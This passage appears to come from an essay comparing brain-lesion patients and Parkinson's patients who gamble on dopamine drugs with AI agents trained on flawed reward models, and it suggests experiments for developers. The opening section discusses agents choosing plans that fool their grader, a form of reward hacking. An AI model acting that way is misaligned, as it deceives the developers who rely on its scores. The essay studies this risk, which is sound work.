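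A third suggestion in the discussion was to choose a plan at random, giving higher-scoring plans better odds. This helps when the scores are close. But under the preference formula used for reward models, an honest plan that scores 20 points below a misleading one would be chosen only about once in 500 million times.

Experiments on over-optimised reward models support Turner's second and third premises, since stronger selection found answers that the reward model overrated. They don't show that any model aimed for a high score, because training can produce these answers in a model without that aim. A direct test would need two equally capable agents, one that cares about grades and one that cares about results, and a plan that fools the grader while spoiling the result. Turner's argument predicts that only the first agent will knowingly choose this plan. If the second chose it just as often,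 or if graders remained accurate as planners improved, that would count against him. But researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell which aim an agent has.

### Where patients and agents differ

EVR wasn't trying to maximise his own feeling of approval, and he compared a handful of restaurants, not thousands. The comparison between patients and AI agents also fails in other ways:

| | Patient with vmPFC damage | AI agent |
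|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | A working evaluator shaped his knowledge and habits for decades | It may have learned from a faulty evaluator from the start |
| What the damage removes | Several functions at once, and sometimes connections between other areas | Developers can remove a single component, though it may do several jobs |
| When the evaluator acts | While he learns and while he chooses | Many critics act only in training |
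| Pressure on the evaluator | He considers a few options at a time | Selection or training may push the score very hard |
| Standard for a bad choice | His own earlier choices and wishes | What the developer intended |

Because of the first difference, EVR's test scores are a limited guide for developers of agents that never had a sound evaluator. The two patients injured in infancy, who did badly on the same tests, are a better comparison for those agents.

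The second makes it risky to explain any one symptom by the loss of evaluation. A patient who can't picture next year clearly, notices less about other people and lacks the drive to get up in the morning may choose badly even if his values are sound. An engineer who disables part of a network can face the same problem, but she can restore that part, remove another and repeat the same test many times.

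Agents with a critic that acts only in training should be compared less with EVR than with patients who keep choosing a picture after it stops bringing rewards, because those patients' trouble starts only when they have something new to learn.

The last difference is that most AI agents have no healthy earlier state to compare them with. Damasio could say that his patients had changed for the worse because their choices differed from those they had made before the damage. If an agent's evaluator rates plans differently than its developer would, the agent may be pursuing what it values perfectly well, and be faulty only relative to what the developer wanted.

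### Gambling and dopamine drugs

Some people with Parkinson's disease are a closer match for an agent that has trained on a faulty score. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors. In 2000, doctors first reported that some patients on drugs that replace or imitate dopamine had started to gamble compulsively. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (2014) explains that this was surprising because people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being cautious and rigid.

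The largest early study, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, covered 3,090 patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, researchers picked patients at random from scheduled visits to clinics in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about gambling, sex, shopping and eating. A drug manufacturer supported the study. The rates below come from MDedge's report on the conference where Weintraub presented the results.

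A study of people with Parkinson's can't easily separate the effects of the drugs from those of the disease. The last column therefore gives results from *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) for people who took dopamine agonists for benign pituitary tumours. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of having the disorder were twice as high among people taking the drugs.

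| Disorder | Parkinson's, on an agonist | Parkinson's, no agonist | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, pituitary tumours (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those studied | 17% | 7% | 2.72 | 2.39 (1.78 to 3.21) |
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 | 1.94 (0.84 to 4.49) |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 | 3.11 (1.93 to 5.02) |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 | 1.46 (0.59 to 3.36) |
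| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 | – |

The similar overall figures suggest that the drugs, not only Parkinson's, cause these disorders. For gambling alone, the pituitary result is compatible with both no effect and a fourfold increase in the odds. All these studies were observational, so patients who received agonists may have differed from the others in age or other ways.

More recent studies of Parkinson's mostly agree about the link but not about how common the problem is. In a 2021 European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 4.2% of patients reported compulsive gambling and about 45% reported at least one impulsive behaviour. The survey also counted excessive hobbies and overuse of medication, which partly explains its high total. In a Brazilian study, *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), 42 of 90 patients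 had symptoms on a screening questionnaire, most commonly binge eating. *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* (2025) identifies differing definitions and diagnostic methods as a considerable problem in comparing such figures.

The risk of impulse control disorders also seems to depend on the drug. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease*, followed patients in Hong Kong and found a lower risk with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole.

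Many neuroscientists think that dopamine cells signal an error much like a critic's. The cells fire more when a result is better than expected and pause when it is worse. An agonist keeps acting on the receptors during the pauses, so it may weaken the lesson of a loss. Suppose a slot machine takes $1 on nine plays out of ten and pays a profit of $8 on the other. A player loses 10 cents a play on average, and someone who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value each play at about −$0.10. If losses change his estimate only half as much as wins do, it will settle where the two balance:

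0.1 × (8 − *Q*) = ½ × 0.9 × (*Q* + 1), so *Q* ≈ $0.64.

He now expects to gain 64 cents from a game that costs him 10. His evaluator is biased, and more experience won't correct it, because the fault lies in how he learns from experience. He can still plan soundly how to get to the casino and where to borrow money. He resembles a language model trained for a long time on a reward model that overrates something. Slot machine designers also want people to keep playing, so they search for weaknesses in his judgement, as the attackers did with KataGo.

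The resemblance has limits. Most people who take these drugs don't gamble compulsively, and a personal or family history of addiction raises the risk, so the drug is only part of the cause. The gambler also wants to win money and is wrong about how to get it, whereas the planner in Turner's argument wants a high score from its own evaluator.

Unlike a lesion, the problem is often reversible. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps. How quickly it helps could show what the drug does. If the drug distorts only learning, the gambler will keep his inflated estimate after the dose falls and will have to lose more money to correct it. With a learning rate of 0.05, the game would stop looking worthwhile after about 39 more plays on average. If he loses interest without playing again, the drug must also have affected his choices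 directly.

### What a designer can infer

The lesion cases give designers good reason to test agents on choices that have consequences, not only on questions about what somebody should do. EVR answered such questions well while he was ruining his life. His case alone shows that good answers don't guarantee good choices, but it doesn't show how often AI agents have the same problem. Developers can find that out only by comparing what an agent recommends with what it does when it has to act.

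The cases also give developers reason to measure prediction, evaluation and action separately before trying to repair an agent that chooses badly. For each failed task, a developer can check whether the agent foresaw the result, whether it rated that result correctly and whether it acted on its rating. Doctors rarely managed to check all three for the same patient and decision.

Finding out whether AI agents need a value function, or something like emotion, requires experiments on AI. A developer could train copies of one model with and without a learned critic, give them equal computing power and compare them on long tasks. In the VinePPO experiments, which made a similar comparison in mathematics, better estimates of value made learning faster. To test Sutskever's idea that simple emotions are robust, a developer could give one agent a few fixed signals, comparable to hunger or fear, and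 another a complex learned evaluator, then compare them in an environment unlike the one they trained in.

We can learn even less from patients about how hard a developer can safely optimise against a reward model, because no patient has chosen among 60,000 options or trained for millions of rounds on a single score. The gamblers show that a distorted learning signal can mislead a capable planner for a long time. But the point at which a particular reward model starts to do more harm than good depends on that model's errors, so a developer has to measure it.
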